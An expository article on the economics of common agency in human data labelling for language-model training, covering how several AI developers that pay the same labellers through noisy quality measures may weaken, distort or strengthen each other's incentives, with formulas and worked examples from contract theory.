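# Common agency and human labelling: do several AI developers paying the same workers undermine each other's incentives?

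## How labellers are paid, and why a second buyer might matter

Companies that develop large language models pay people, called labellers, to compare, rate, write and check text, and use the results to train and test their models. A buyer is whoever pays the labellers, either a developer or a vendor that recruits labellers and sells their work to developers. The buyer sees the finished label but not the care that went into it. Economists call this problem moral hazard, meaning that the person paid chooses how much effort to make and the payer cannot observe it.

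Many labellers work for more than one buyer. Economists call it common agency when several parties separately offer contracts to the same person. Bernheim and Whinston set out the general theory in *Common Agency* (1986) with other cases in mind, such as a sales agent who carries several manufacturers' products or a firm that answers to several tax authorities. For labelling, the question is whether one buyer's way of paying weakens, distorts or strengthens the effect of another's.

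### What labellers produce

The most familiar product is the preference comparison. A labeller reads a prompt and two candidate responses, and marks the better one. The developer fits a reward model to many such choices. This second model scores each response, and the gap between two scores predicts how often people will prefer one response to the other. In the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of preferring response 1 is exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the scores. Equal scores predict an even split, and a gap of 2.2 predicts that about 90 percent of readers will choose the higher-scoring response. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to adjust the language model towards responses that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rival method, direct preference optimisation, uses the same pairs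 to adjust the language model without a separate reward model.

Careless labels can make a reward model understate how strongly people prefer one response to another. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a labeller who treats a share η of the comparisons carefully and in effect flips a coin on the rest. Suppose 90 percent of careful readers would prefer response A to response B. If η is 0.6, A wins only 74 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5), and a reward model fitted to those labels will put the two responses about half as far apart as it should, even though no single label looks wrong. The paper cites noise rates above 20 percent in many preference datasets, though it is hard to say which labels count as errors when readers honestly differ.

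Labellers also write answers. Developers train models to imitate these answers or use them as references for judging a model's own attempts.

A third product is the rubric, a list of grading criteria. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, define the reward from a rubric as a weighted sum of the scores that a judge, often another language model, gives a response on each criterion. This total is then used in training. A rubric for a question about chest pain might give five points for telling the reader to seek emergency care, three for asking about current medication and one for plain language. A response that meets only the first and last criteria earns six points out of nine. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a comparison reduces all of this to one choice, without recording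 which aspects were right or wrong.

Language models write some rubrics. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), strong models draft the criteria from reference answers that stand in for expert supervision, so a poor reference answer makes a poor rubric. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) adds new criteria during training and reports gains of up to 8 percentage points over training on human-written rubrics alone. Where methods like these spread, a developer may buy fewer human judgements, but each one affects more of the training signal. A careless criterion or reference answer can affect every response that the judge scores against it, while a careless comparison spoils only one data point.

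### One labeller and one buyer

A buyer who wants careful labelling can only pay for some sign of care. When tasks have right answers, one sign is accuracy on golden questions, which are tasks with known answers that the buyer mixes in with the rest. Preference comparisons often have no right answer, so a buyer may ask an expert to redo a sample. Liu and colleagues calculate that on three of the four datasets they studied, telling careful from careless labellers would take between 100 and 500 checked comparisons per person, even under very favourable assumptions. Checking that many is impractical when each labeller produces 1,000 labels a week, because a buyer with that much expert time could have the experts do the labelling.

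They propose instead to show labellers some comparisons twice and count how often the two answers agree. Someone who answers at random will agree with themselves half the time, while a careful labeller nearly always will. The measure is cheap but still noisy. With 25 repeated items, a labeller who takes care over 80 percent of the work will quite often, by chance, look like one who takes care over 70 or 90 percent.

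Pay that depends on such a measure therefore depends partly on luck. The standard way to analyse this is the linear model that Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, use. Pay is s + bx, where x is measured performance, s is the fixed fee, and b is the incentive rate, the amount by which pay rises when measured performance rises by one unit. Performance equals effort a plus random error with variance σ². Effort costs the labeller ca²/2, so each further bit of care is more tiresome than the last. The labeller is risk-averse to a degree r, and would accept a lower average income in exchange for a steadier one. In money terms the contract is worth

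s + ba − ca²/2 − rb²σ²/2

to the labeller. The last term is the risk premium, the compensation a person needs for bearing the uncertainty. It grows with the square of the incentive rate, so doubling the rate quadruples it.

The labeller picks the effort at which one more unit of care costs as much as it earns, which gives a = b/c. The buyer anticipates this. If a unit of effort is worth v to the buyer, the best incentive rate is

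b = v / (1 + rcσ²).

*Scalable Principal-Agent Contract Design via Gradient-Based Optimization* (Galanti, Bookseller and Ray, 2025) uses this solution, with v equal to 1, to check a numerical method for harder contracts. If the measure is perfect or the labeller is indifferent to risk, the buyer passes on the full value of effort to the labeller. Otherwise, the noisier the measure, the weaker the link between pay and performance should be.

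In an invented example, full care over a week (a = 1) is worth $100 more to the buyer than no care, and costs the labeller the equivalent of $50 in effort. The noise and the labeller's risk aversion are such that rcσ² = 1. The best rate is then $50, and the labeller works at half care. That yields $50 of value, less $12.50 of effort and a $12.50 risk premium, for a net gain of $25. If the buyer instead set the rate at the full $100, the labeller would work at full care, but effort and risk would cost $50 each, leaving no net gain.

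The fixed fee is set so that labellers accept the contract, which must leave them at least as well off as refusing it would. Economists call this requirement the participation constraint. If refusing is worth $200 a week, expected pay in the example must reach $225 to make up for that and for the effort and risk of the work. Performance pay averages $25, and the fixed fee provides the other $200. Raising or lowering the fee moves money between the two sides without changing effort, provided the labeller still accepts.

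Real bonus schemes are often cruder than linear pay, giving a bonus on top of base pay only to workers who pass a check. Liu and colleagues compare the two forms as the number n of checked items grows. Under linear pay, the buyer's shortfall, compared with what it would get if it could see quality directly, shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Under the pass-or-fail bonus, it shrinks much more slowly, as 1/√(n log n). This result gives some reason beyond convenience to take the linear model seriously for labelling.

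### Adding a second buyer

With two buyers, each chooses a contract while the other does the same. An equilibrium is a set of contracts that no buyer would change on its own, given the others' contracts and the way the labeller would respond. The joint optimum is the contract the buyers would choose if they acted as one buyer that still could not see effort. The half-care outcome above is the best a single buyer can do with a noisy measure, so only losses beyond that come from having a second buyer.

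Two buyers who pay the same labeller need not interfere with each other's incentives. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider one employer who sets pay for several tasks, and show that if the measurement errors are independent and effort on one task does not change the cost of effort on another, the employer should set each rate as if the other tasks did not exist. The same algebra applies when the tasks belong to different buyers, each of which pays only for its own. Each buyer's best rate does not depend on the other's, and the rates they choose separately are the ones they would choose jointly. This assumes that income from one buyer does not change the labeller's attitude to risk in pay from the other, and that the same bad luck does not affect both buyers' measures. If these assumptions hold, interference requires some other link between the two contracts, and labelling has four obvious candidates.

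Data is non-rival, so a vendor can supply the same comparisons to a second developer at almost no extra cost. If one buyer's bonus already secures careful work, the other gets careful labels even if it pays nothing for care, so it is tempted to let its rival pay the bonus. Suppose full care in the example is worth $100 to each of two buyers. Acting as one, they would value it at $200 and set an incentive rate of $100, twice what either would choose alone. If they set their rates separately, the two may not add up to $100.

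Buyers who want different work from the same person still compete for that person's limited hours and attention. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) warns project managers that annotators on commercial platforms can choose between projects and gravitate to the easier or better-paid ones. Bernheim and Whinston noticed a similar conflict among manufacturers who share a sales agent, who compete for the agent's effort even when their products hardly compete.

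The linear model can express this with one more term in the cost of effort, ka₁a₂, where k is positive if work for one buyer makes work for the other more tiring. Effort for the first buyer becomes

a₁ = (cb₁ − kb₂) / (c² − k²).

With c = 100 as before, k = 50, and a rate of $50 from each buyer, each buyer gets a third of full care. If the second buyer raises its rate to $70, the first gets only a fifth of full care, although its own contract has not changed. Holmstrom and Milgrom stress that a single employer with two tasks can encourage one by cutting the reward for the other, but a buyer cannot cut a rival's rates.

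**Shared training and habits.** Someone who has learned to check citations for one buyer will probably check them faster for the next. This makes k negative in the formula, so the second buyer's incentives help the first. With k = −25, the same rise from $50 to $70 lifts care for the first buyer from 0.67 to 0.72. Each buyer may then spend too little on good habits, because part of the benefit goes to someone else. The formula is only a rough guide to training, because training takes effort in one month and brings benefits in later ones.

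In the one-buyer model of Liu and colleagues, a labeller who refuses the contract gets what they call leisure utility. With a second buyer, a labeller who refuses may work for the other buyer instead. In the linear model, a better alternative raises the fixed fee but doesn't change effort. This conclusion changes if a buyer relies on the threat of dismissal instead of a bonus, because a labeller who can start work for a rival the next day has little to lose from being dismissed.

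Competition between buyers can also strengthen workers' incentives. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016) on contract theory describes Bengt Holmström's model of career concerns, in which employers in a competitive labour market reward good performance with higher future earnings because the employee would otherwise leave. This gives people a reason to work hard even without a bonus. For labellers, it would require the next buyer to learn something about the quality of their past work.

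More than one of these links can be at work between the same two buyers, and they need not pull in the same direction.

### Existence, number and efficiency

Complaints that buyers "undermine" one another run together three separate questions.

One question is whether an equilibrium exists. If none does, any set of contracts leaves at least one buyer with a reason to change its own, so pay does not settle. Theorems about the form of contracts often leave this question open. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (2026), for instance, extends a result about linear pay to several principals (the theoretical term for buyers), but notes that the theorem does not establish that an equilibrium exists and treats existence separately, under extra assumptions.

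Another question is whether there is more than one equilibrium. Equilibria may differ in ways that matter only to the buyers. For example, two buyers could split a $200 fixed fee equally or three to one, and the labeller would work just as hard. Equilibria may also differ in the work the labeller does. Bernheim and Whinston observe that their model always has an equilibrium in which nobody hires the agent, because a buyer who expects the others to offer terrible terms may as well do the same. The model can also have an equilibrium in which everybody gains from the work.

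The remaining question is whether equilibrium effort is below or above the joint optimum. A market with a single equilibrium and stable pay can still get too little care from its labellers because each buyer relies on the others to pay the bonus. Buyers competing for the same hours may instead set incentive rates too high as they try to draw labellers' attention from each other, and so pay labellers to bear more risk than the extra care is worth. Constantly changing pay rates would not settle the question either, since they could reflect changing demand for different kinds of data.

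## The general theory: several principals and one hidden effort

Bernheim and Whinston study several buyers who care about the same hidden choice by a worker and each pay for it separately. Separate contracts can do as well as a joint one if the worker is indifferent to risk. If the worker dislikes risk, separate contracts generally don't reach the joint optimum, usually because they lead to too little effort.

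### Undoing the other buyers' offers

The model has J buyers (the principals) and one labeller (the agent). The labeller makes a single hidden choice, such as how carefully to check a batch of answers, and this choice sets the odds of each possible outcome. An outcome may be worth different amounts to different buyers. The buyers are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average gain after paying the labeller.

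All the buyers make their offers at the same time. Every buyer observes the outcome, so each offer can list a payment for every possible outcome. The labeller sees all the offers, then chooses how to work or refuses the job. Only total pay matters to this decision, since a dollar from one buyer is as good as a dollar from another.

Each buyer can therefore set the total bonus to whatever it likes. Suppose the others together offer a $50 bonus for a clean batch, and one buyer wants the total to be $20. It can offer to pay $30 less for a clean batch than for a flawed one. Bernheim and Whinston describe every offer as two steps, in which the buyer first cancels the others' offers and then chooses the total scheme it wants the labeller to face.

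In symbols, let Y be total pay, which varies with the outcome, let qᵢ be the value of the outcome to buyer i, and let Y₋ᵢ be what the other buyers pay. Buyer i pays the difference, Y − Y₋ᵢ. It chooses the total scheme Y, and with it the labeller's action a, to make the average of

qᵢ + Y₋ᵢ − Y

as large as possible. In equilibrium one total scheme, Y₀, must be the best choice for every buyer at once. It must then also be the best choice for the sum of their J objectives, which is the average of

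q + (J − 1)Y₀ − JY,

where q is the value of the outcome to all the buyers together. This is the core of their Lemma 1. The lemma also works in reverse: if a scheme maximises this expression and leaves the buyers jointly no worse off than if the labeller refused, there is a way to divide it into separate offers that form an equilibrium. A problem about J contracts thus becomes a problem about one.

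Dividing the expression by J gives q/J + (J − 1)Y₀/J − Y. A buyer who considers changing total pay counts only 1/J of the joint gain but pays for the whole change. When the buyers value the work equally, 1/J of the joint gain is each buyer's own gain. When they don't, their offers equalise their shares. In the equilibrium that Bernheim and Whinston construct, each buyer in effect passes 1/J of its gain to every other buyer without paying them directly, because it pays the labeller more in the outcomes it likes and the others pay less.

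### When separate contracts lose something

The buyers end up paying the lowest possible total cost for whatever effort they induce (Theorem 1). If a cheaper scheme would produce the same effort, any one buyer could undo the others' offers, put the cheaper scheme in place and keep the entire saving. In this model, the buyers' combined pay can therefore be wasteful only by inducing the wrong amount of effort.

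To see when that happens, it helps to rearrange the expression in Lemma 1 as

(q − Y) + (J − 1)(Y₀ − Y).

The first bracket is the buyers' joint profit, which the joint optimum maximises by definition. The second is the difference between what the existing scheme would pay for some other action and the cost of the cheapest scheme that induces that action. If the existing scheme would pay more than necessary for lower effort, a buyer can save money by moving the labeller to lower effort, so the joint optimum may not be an equilibrium.

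With a risk-neutral labeller, this saving is never available. The labeller has already turned down lower effort under the existing scheme because the pay for it would not make up for the better alternative, so no cheaper scheme could lead the labeller to choose it. A joint buyer would also lose nothing to hidden effort, since it could pass on the full value of effort to the labeller, as in the single-buyer model, and recover the money through the fixed fee.

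More generally, Theorem 2 shows that whenever joint buyers could do as well as if they saw effort directly, separate buyers can too. This also holds if the labeller does not care which action to take, or would take the right one for a flat wage. One such case is a pure conflict, where any gain for one buyer is an equal loss for the others. A joint buyer would then have no reason to offer any incentive, and the separate buyers' bonuses cancel out to a flat wage. In all these cases the joint optimum is an equilibrium, and no group of buyers could do better for themselves by changing their offers together.

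Theorem 3 covers a risk-averse labeller whose pay must vary with the outcome to get the right effort. Suppose the buyers are at the joint optimum, and one of them trims the reward for good outcomes and raises the pay for bad ones, leaving the labeller equally well off at the current level of effort. Because pay is now steadier, its average can fall, but the labeller also works slightly less hard. For the buyers as a group, the saving and the loss from lower effort cancel out, since otherwise they would not have been at the optimum. But the buyer who made the change keeps all of the saving and bears only 1/J of the loss, so it gains, and the joint optimum is not an equilibrium.

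This argument holds only if effort responds smoothly to pay. If the labeller can only choose between a few widely spaced levels of care, a small cut in the bonus may cause a large drop in quality, and even 1/J of that loss can deter a developer from making the cut.

Equilibrium effort that misses the joint optimum could be too high or too low. Theorem 4 establishes the direction when the labeller chooses a single level of effort, dislikes both effort and risk, and the cheapest pay scheme for inducing slightly more effort adds most to the pay for outcomes that already pay best. Under these conditions, the buyers would jointly gain from a little more effort than they get in equilibrium. If joint profit is also concave in effort, so that it rises to a single peak, equilibrium effort is below the joint optimum. Economists call this free-riding because each buyer leaves it to the others to pay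 for incentives that benefit them all.

### A worked example

The linear model from the single-buyer case shows how large the shortfall can be. Effort e costs the labeller e²/2. Each of J buyers gains b from a unit of effort (b is now a value, not an incentive rate). Buyer i pays a fixed fee sᵢ plus an incentive rate βᵢ, and all the buyers use the same noisy measure. The rates add up to B and the fees to S. R is the labeller's risk aversion multiplied by the variance of the noise.

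As with a single buyer, the labeller's effort equals the incentive rate, e = B. The contracts together are worth S + B²/2 − RB²/2 to the labeller.

If the buyers act jointly, they choose B to maximise the value of effort less its cost and the risk premium:

JbB − B²/2 − RB²/2.

Setting the derivative to zero gives Jb − B − RB = 0, so

B = Jb / (1 + R).

If they act separately, buyer i receives bB − βᵢB − sᵢ and sets its fee as low as the labeller will accept. Bonuses from the other buyers help to keep the labeller, so they allow this buyer to lower its own fee. Substituting the lowest acceptable fee gives

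bB + B₋ᵢB − B²/2 − RB²/2 + a constant,

where B₋ᵢ is the sum of the other buyers' rates. Buyer i takes that sum as given, so its best rate satisfies b + B₋ᵢ − B − RB = 0, or b − βᵢ = RB. Adding up this condition for all J buyers gives Jb − B = JRB, and so

B = Jb / (1 + JR).

The joint buyer's condition has RB where this one has JRB. The separate buyers count the cost of risk J times because a buyer that raises its rate must compensate the labeller for the full increase in the risk premium but gains only its own b from the extra effort.

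With b = 1 and R = 1, the results are as follows.

| Number of buyers | Total rate if joint | Total rate if separate | Each separate buyer's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

Three separate buyers get half the effort they would get jointly, and lose a quarter of the net gain (1.69 instead of 2.25). An agreement to offer the joint rate would not hold without enforcement. If each buyer had agreed to offer 0.5, any one of them would do best by cutting its own rate to zero. Effort would fall from 1.5 to 1, so that buyer would lose 0.5 but save 0.75 in bonuses. The other two would each be 0.25 worse off.

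In the earlier example, two buyers had a joint rate of $100. If they pay separately on one shared measure, then by the same formula each offers $33.33, and the labeller works at two-thirds of full care.

Each new buyer in the table makes the existing ones cut their rates, but total effort rises, and every existing buyer gets more care for a smaller bonus. The buyers undermine each other only in comparison with what they could do together, or with a single buyer that values the work as much as all of them combined. The size of this loss depends heavily on noise. At R = 0, the joint rate and the combined separate rates both equal Jb. With three separate buyers at R = 0.1, the combined rate is only 15 percent below the joint rate, so in this model better measurement of quality reduces free-riding as well as the risk premium.

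Other models show the same pattern. Mastrolia and Ren (2017), in *Principal-Agent Problem with Common Agency without Communication*, study two principals whose shared agent works continuously over time. In their simplest case, effort is proportional to 1/(1 + 2R) with separate principals and 1/(1 + R) with a merged one, so separate principals get less effort unless the agent is risk-neutral (R = 0). The guaranteed part of the agent's pay is also lower with separate principals, because the agent does less work.

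Risk-neutrality does not always remove the problem, however. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* considers a risk-neutral worker whose total pay cannot be negative. With three buyers, b = 1 and the same cost of effort, its formulas also give 0.75 for separate buyers and 1.5 for joint ones. Buyers cannot recover generous bonuses by charging the worker a fixed fee, so incentives are costly even without a risk premium.

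### Whether an equilibrium exists, and how many

All of these comparisons assume that an equilibrium exists. Bernheim and Whinston proved that one does in the cases covered by Theorem 2, where separate contracting loses nothing, and in two special cases beyond those. They had found neither a general proof nor a counterexample.

The first special case (Theorem 5) is a risk-averse labeller with only two possible actions. An invented example with three buyers shows why this case works. A labeller will do careless work for a flat $200. The cheapest way to get careful work is to pay $235 if the batch passes a check and $185 if it fails. Careful batches pass nine times in ten, so careful work earns $230 on average. Careless batches pass four times in ten, so careless work would earn $205 on average, but the labeller values that uncertain income the same as a sure $200.

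A joint buyer would pay for care if it were worth more than the extra $30. With three separate buyers, the conditions in the proof imply that care is an equilibrium if it is worth at least $40 to them in total, and carelessness is an equilibrium if care is worth at most $90. These ranges overlap, so at least one of the two outcomes is an equilibrium whatever care is worth. The ranges would meet or overlap with other numbers too, because the cheapest scheme that secures care never pays careless workers more on average than careful ones.

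The overlap also means that the same buyers can end up in either equilibrium, the joint optimum or an outcome with no care at all. Suppose care is worth $20 to each of them. If all three pay a third of the pass-or-fail scheme, a buyer that switched the labeller to flat pay would save $13.33 but lose $20, so none does. If all three pay a third of the flat wage, a buyer that wanted care would have to cover the extra $30 alone for a gain of $20, so again none switches.

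The second special case (Theorem 6) allows many actions but requires the available odds to form a continuous range. It also requires the cost of inducing an action to be convex, meaning that getting odds halfway between those of two actions must cost no more than the average of the two actions' costs. Bernheim and Whinston knew of no general condition that would guarantee this. *Common Agency: Existence of an Equilibrium in the Case of Two Outcomes* (Fraysse, 1993) later covered the case of only two outcomes, such as pass and fail, rather than only two actions.

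It is hard to prove that an equilibrium exists because a buyer's best offers may be far apart, with worse ones in between. A small change in the other buyers' offers can then make its best offer jump from one to another. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* avoids this difficulty by assuming that the cost of effort has a convenient mathematical form, and proves that an equilibrium with linear pay exists for any number of buyers. The linear example above has a solution for a similar reason, though its formula assumes that everyone uses linear contracts. *Information Sharing in Common Agency* (Maier and Ottaviani, 2008) uses the same kind of model and notes that a buyer facing a linear contract can do no better than to offer one too, but that there may be other equilibria with non-linear pay.

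Even when effort is the same in every equilibrium, the buyers' profits can differ. The offers that Bernheim and Whinston construct include a fixed amount for each buyer, and these amounts can take any values that add up to zero and leave every buyer willing to take part. In the three-buyer linear example, suppose the labeller's alternative is worth 0.6. The fees must then add up to 0.6, but the model does not determine how the buyers split them. If each buyer pays 0.2, each ends up with about 0.36. If one pays 0.5 and the others pay 0.05 each, the first keeps only 0.06 and the others keep 0.51 each. The buyer paying 0.5 cannot gain by cutting its fee, because the labeller would then refuse to work for any of them.

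This means we cannot answer some questions from the theory alone, such as whether a large developer pays more than its share of labellers' fixed fees. Economists usually add an assumption to choose among equilibria. Maier and Ottaviani assume that each buyer gets a constant share of the total gain. *Information alliance in common agency* (Costa Lima, Moreira and colleagues, 2026) describes multiple equilibria as typical of such models, and studies those in which the buyers behave alike and do as well as possible.

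### How well the assumptions fit labelling

The assumption that every buyer sees the same outcome fits labelling worst. A developer knows how a labeller scored on its own golden questions, but normally won't know how the labeller scored on a rival's. It therefore cannot undo the rival's bonus, which is the step Lemma 1 depends on.

This matters most when buyers value the work differently. Suppose a unit of effort is worth 2.5 to one buyer and 0.25 to each of two others, with R = 1 as before. The theory still predicts a total rate of 0.75, because the total depends only on the number of buyers and the total value of effort. The large buyer offers a rate of 1.75, and each small buyer offers −0.5, which means paying the labeller less when the work turns out well. The small buyers are in effect selling the labeller insurance against the large buyer's bonus. If they could not see the large buyer's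 measure, or could not pay less for better work, they would set a rate of zero on it. The large buyer would then set a rate of 1.25, much closer to the joint optimum of 1.5.

Maier and Ottaviani study two buyers who benefit from the same effort but each see only their own noisy measure of it. Whatever the other buyer pays, each sets the rate it would choose as the only buyer, b/(1 + rcσ²), where σ² is now the noise in its own measure. A larger bonus from the other buyer lowers the fee needed to keep the labeller, which makes effort cheaper to buy, but it also makes further effort more costly to induce. With linear pay and this cost of effort, the two effects cancel exactly.

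Buyers in this version do not respond to each other's bonuses, but they still offer too little, because neither counts the other's gain. If each values full care at $100 and has an independent check as noisy as the one in the earlier example, each sets a rate of $50, for a total of $100. A joint buyer using both checks would set a total of $133. Theorem 1 also fails, because the cheapest scheme weights each check in inverse proportion to its noise, while separate buyers with equal stakes put too much weight on the noisier one.

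Sharing the measures would give both buyers better information but also let them free-ride on each other's bonuses. For identical buyers, these effects cancel out. Maier and Ottaviani find that sharing reduces the total gain if the buyer with the noisier measure also cares somewhat less about the work, but not if it cares much less.

In the classic model, the labeller also makes a single choice that affects every developer. Bhaskar, Pyne and Saxena (2026), in *Contracts with Cooperating Principals*, identify this as the main difference between common agency and their own model, where the agent can choose a different action for each principal. The classic model does not fit a labeller who is careful on one developer's project and careless on another's. The model comes closest to labelling when several developers buy the same batch of data and can all check its quality.

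Finally, in the model, the labeller cannot accept one offer and refuse another. Bernheim and Whinston distinguish intrinsic common agency, as when a firm cannot choose which governments tax it, from delegated common agency, in which the parties choose to deal with a shared agent, as they do in labelling. They think their model applies directly to intrinsic agency, but acknowledge that delegation makes the analysis considerably more complicated. A labeller who can drop one buyer and keep the other need not accept a poor fee from one because the other pays a high bonus, so the 0.5 and 0.05 split in the example might not hold.

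## Models in which each buyer wants different work from the same person

In the general theory, the buyers all care about one choice the worker makes, which is rare in confidential labelling projects. One developer may want careful comparisons of legal answers while another wants rubrics for coding problems, and each checks only its own project. The two contracts affect each other because the labeller's attention is limited. Economists study this case with multitask models, in which a second buyer can make incentives either too strong or too weak.

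### One employer with two tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom built their multitask model for a single employer. Their leading example is the dispute over paying schoolteachers by their students' test scores. Tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, so a bonus for test scores draws teachers' time away from whatever the tests miss. A vendor that pays labellers per comparison has the same problem if it can count comparisons but cannot tell how carefully they were made.

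Suppose an employer values a unit of work on task 1 at v₁ and a unit on task 2 at v₂, but can measure only task 1. Effort t₁ and t₂ on the two tasks costs the worker (t₁² + t₂²)/2 + kt₁t₂. As before, k is positive when one task makes the other more tiring, and R combines risk aversion with noise. With these costs, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best incentive rate on task 1 becomes

B₁ = (v₁ − kv₂) / (1 + R(1 − k²)).

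If both tasks are worth 1, R = 1 and k = 0.5, the best rate is 0.29. An employer with no interest in task 2 would set 0.57. The employer who values both tasks therefore halves the bonus on the one it can measure, to protect the one it can't. (The formula assumes that the worker does some of task 2 without a bonus, as most teachers would.)

In an extreme case, the employer should pay no bonus at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a building contractor who divides a single pool of attention between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and courtesy and care over details, which the homeowner cannot. They assume that people willingly work up to a point for a fixed wage and divide their time as asked. Any bonus for finishing on time would draw all of the contractor's attention to the deadline. If the job is worthless without courtesy and care, a fixed wage is best, even for a contractor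 who is indifferent to risk.

An employer can also protect a task by forbidding other work. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the harder the main job is to measure, the weaker the bonus should be and the more outside activities the employer should rule out. The employer should forbid the activities that would take up too much of the worker's time at the current bonus, which are not necessarily the least valuable ones. This suggests that buyers who measure care badly have the most to gain from barring their labellers from working for others. However, the model assumes that the rewards of outside work are fixed, whereas a rival developer can raise its pay in response.

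A single employer limits its bonus on one task because it also loses if the worker neglects the other. If the tasks belong to different buyers, neither buyer has this reason to limit its bonus.

### Two buyers bidding for attention

Avinash Dixit introduced several principals into the multitask model in *The Making of Economic Policy* (1996). He was thinking of government agencies that answer to several political masters. He returned to the subject in *Power of Incentives in Private versus Public Organizations* (1997). Like Holmstrom and Milgrom, he kept pay linear.

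In a simple labelling example, a legal developer gains 1 from each unit of work on its comparisons, and a coding developer gains 1 from each unit of work on its rubrics. The cost of effort is the same as above, with k = 0.5. Each task has its own independent measurement noise, with R = 1. If B₁ and B₂ are the total incentive rates on the two tasks, the labeller works on each until one more unit of effort costs as much as it earns:

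t₁ + kt₂ = B₁ and t₂ + kt₁ = B₂.

When both rates equal B, effort on each task is B/(1 + k). The joint surplus, which is the value of the work less the cost of effort and the risk premium, is then

(2B − B²)/(1 + k) − RB².

**Joint optimum.** If the two developers acted as one, they would maximize this expression by choosing B = 1/(1 + R(1 + k)) = 0.40, which gives a joint surplus of 0.267.

**Pay on own task only.** Now suppose each developer sets its rate separately and can measure only its own task. If the legal developer raises its rate by one unit, legal work rises by 1/(1 − k²), or 1.33, and coding work falls by k/(1 − k²), or 0.67. The legal developer need not compensate the labeller for the lost coding work, because the labeller loses some pay from the coding developer but saves effort that was costing just as much. It therefore weighs only its own gain from extra legal work against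 the extra risk premium:

(1 − B₁)/(1 − k²) = RB₁.

This gives B₁ = 1/(1 + R(1 − k²)) = 0.57, which is Holmstrom and Milgrom's rate for an employer with no interest in task 2. The coding developer does the same. The labeller now works 43 percent harder on each task than at the joint optimum, but joint surplus falls to 0.218 because the extra work is worth less than what the developers have to pay the labeller for the added effort and risk.

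Neither developer can avoid this result by keeping its own rate low. If both start at 0.40 and only the legal developer raises its rate to 0.57, the legal developer gains 0.034. Coding work falls from 0.27 to 0.15, and the coding developer loses 0.069. Keeping contracts secret would not help either, because each developer's best rate is 0.57 whatever the other pays, at least while both stay in the market.

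**Pay on both tasks.** The result reverses if each developer can also see how the labeller performs for its rival and make pay depend on it. Let p be the rate a developer pays on its own task and q the rate it pays on its rival's, so that the total rate on each task is B = p + q. To get one more unit of work on one task without changing the other, the total rates must rise by 1 on that task and by k on the other, which adds R(1 + k)B to the risk premium. A developer gains 1 − p from an extra unit of its own work and −q from an extra unit of its rival's, so its best rates satisfy

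1 − p = R(1 + k)B and −q = R(1 + k)B.

Adding the two conditions gives 1 − B = 2R(1 + k)B, so B = 1/(1 + 2R(1 + k)) = 0.25. Each developer pays 0.625 on its own task and −0.375 on its rival's, so it docks the labeller's pay for doing well on the other project. Joint surplus is 0.229.

The formula is the same as the one for the joint optimum, except that 2R replaces R. This is Dixit's general result that separate principals who can pay on every task together provide the incentives a single principal would choose if the agent's risk aversion were multiplied by the number of principals. It extends the general theory's account of free-riding on a shared output to several tasks.

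The table gives the total incentive rate on each task for three values of k, with joint surplus in brackets.

| Cost link between tasks | Joint optimum | Each pays on its own task | Each pays on both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = −0.5 (tasks help each other) | 0.67 (1.333) | 0.57 (1.306) | 0.50 (1.250) |
| k = 0 (no link) | 0.50 (0.500) | 0.50 (0.500) | 0.33 (0.444) |
| k = 0.5 (tasks compete) | 0.40 (0.267) | 0.57 (0.218) | 0.25 (0.229) |

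When the tasks compete for the labeller's effort, a second buyer can make incentives too strong or too weak, depending on what the buyers can measure. If work on one task makes the other neither harder nor easier, and each buyer pays only on its own task, there is no distortion. Buyers who can pay on both tasks will penalise work for their rivals even when the tasks are not linked in this way. As in the general theory, a buyer saves money by making the labeller's total pay steadier, while the rival gets less effort.

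Buyers as a group are therefore not always better off when each can see the worker's results on the others' tasks. With R = 1, k must be above about 0.46 for paying on both tasks to do less harm than paying only on one's own. Own-task pay describes confidential projects more closely, but a vendor that showed all its clients a labeller's results on every project would make the penalties possible.

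### When the tasks are close substitutes

If work on one project makes further work on the other almost as tiring as further work on the same project, the two developers may never settle on stable bonus rates. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that inducing even a little effort can carry a fixed cost. A labeller already busy with coding rubrics finds even the first legal comparison tiring, so a very low bonus rate on legal work produces no effort but still exposes the labeller to risk. The legal developer should either set the rate high enough to induce effort or pay no bonus.

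Suppose k = 0.7 in the example, with own-task pay and R = 1. If the coding developer offers no bonus, the legal developer's best rate is 0.50. The coding developer's best response to 0.50 is 0.66, which attracts nearly all of the labeller's effort. The legal developer's best response to 0.66 is to drop its bonus. The coding developer can then cut its rate to 0.50, which gives the legal developer a reason to offer a bonus again, at 0.66.

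The same thing happens whenever k is above about 0.62. If the labeller must take both offers or neither, as in the general theory, no pair of linear own-task contracts that gets any work done is an equilibrium. More complicated contracts might restore such an equilibrium. Developers acting together would avoid the problem, because when k is above about 0.56 they would do better to have each labeller work on only one of the two tasks.

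Actual projects may be much less similar than this, or a labeller may find a change of task refreshing. The value of k has to be estimated from data. Evidence that labellers split their hours between buyers is not enough to determine it, because someone can work for two developers in a week without either job making the other harder.

### When the tasks help each other

When k is negative, as it may be for two projects that need the same fact-checking skills, a bonus from one developer also increases work for the other. With own-task pay and k = −0.5, each developer still sets a rate of 0.57, because the formula for the rate depends only on k². But the joint optimum is now 0.67, so incentives are too weak instead of too strong. The loss is only about 2 percent of joint surplus, compared with 18 percent when k = 0.5.

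If the developers can pay on both tasks, each still penalises its rival's work, though less heavily (−0.25 instead of −0.375). Even though the rival's work makes its own project easier, each developer prefers to put the reward on its own task and use the penalty to reduce the labeller's risk.

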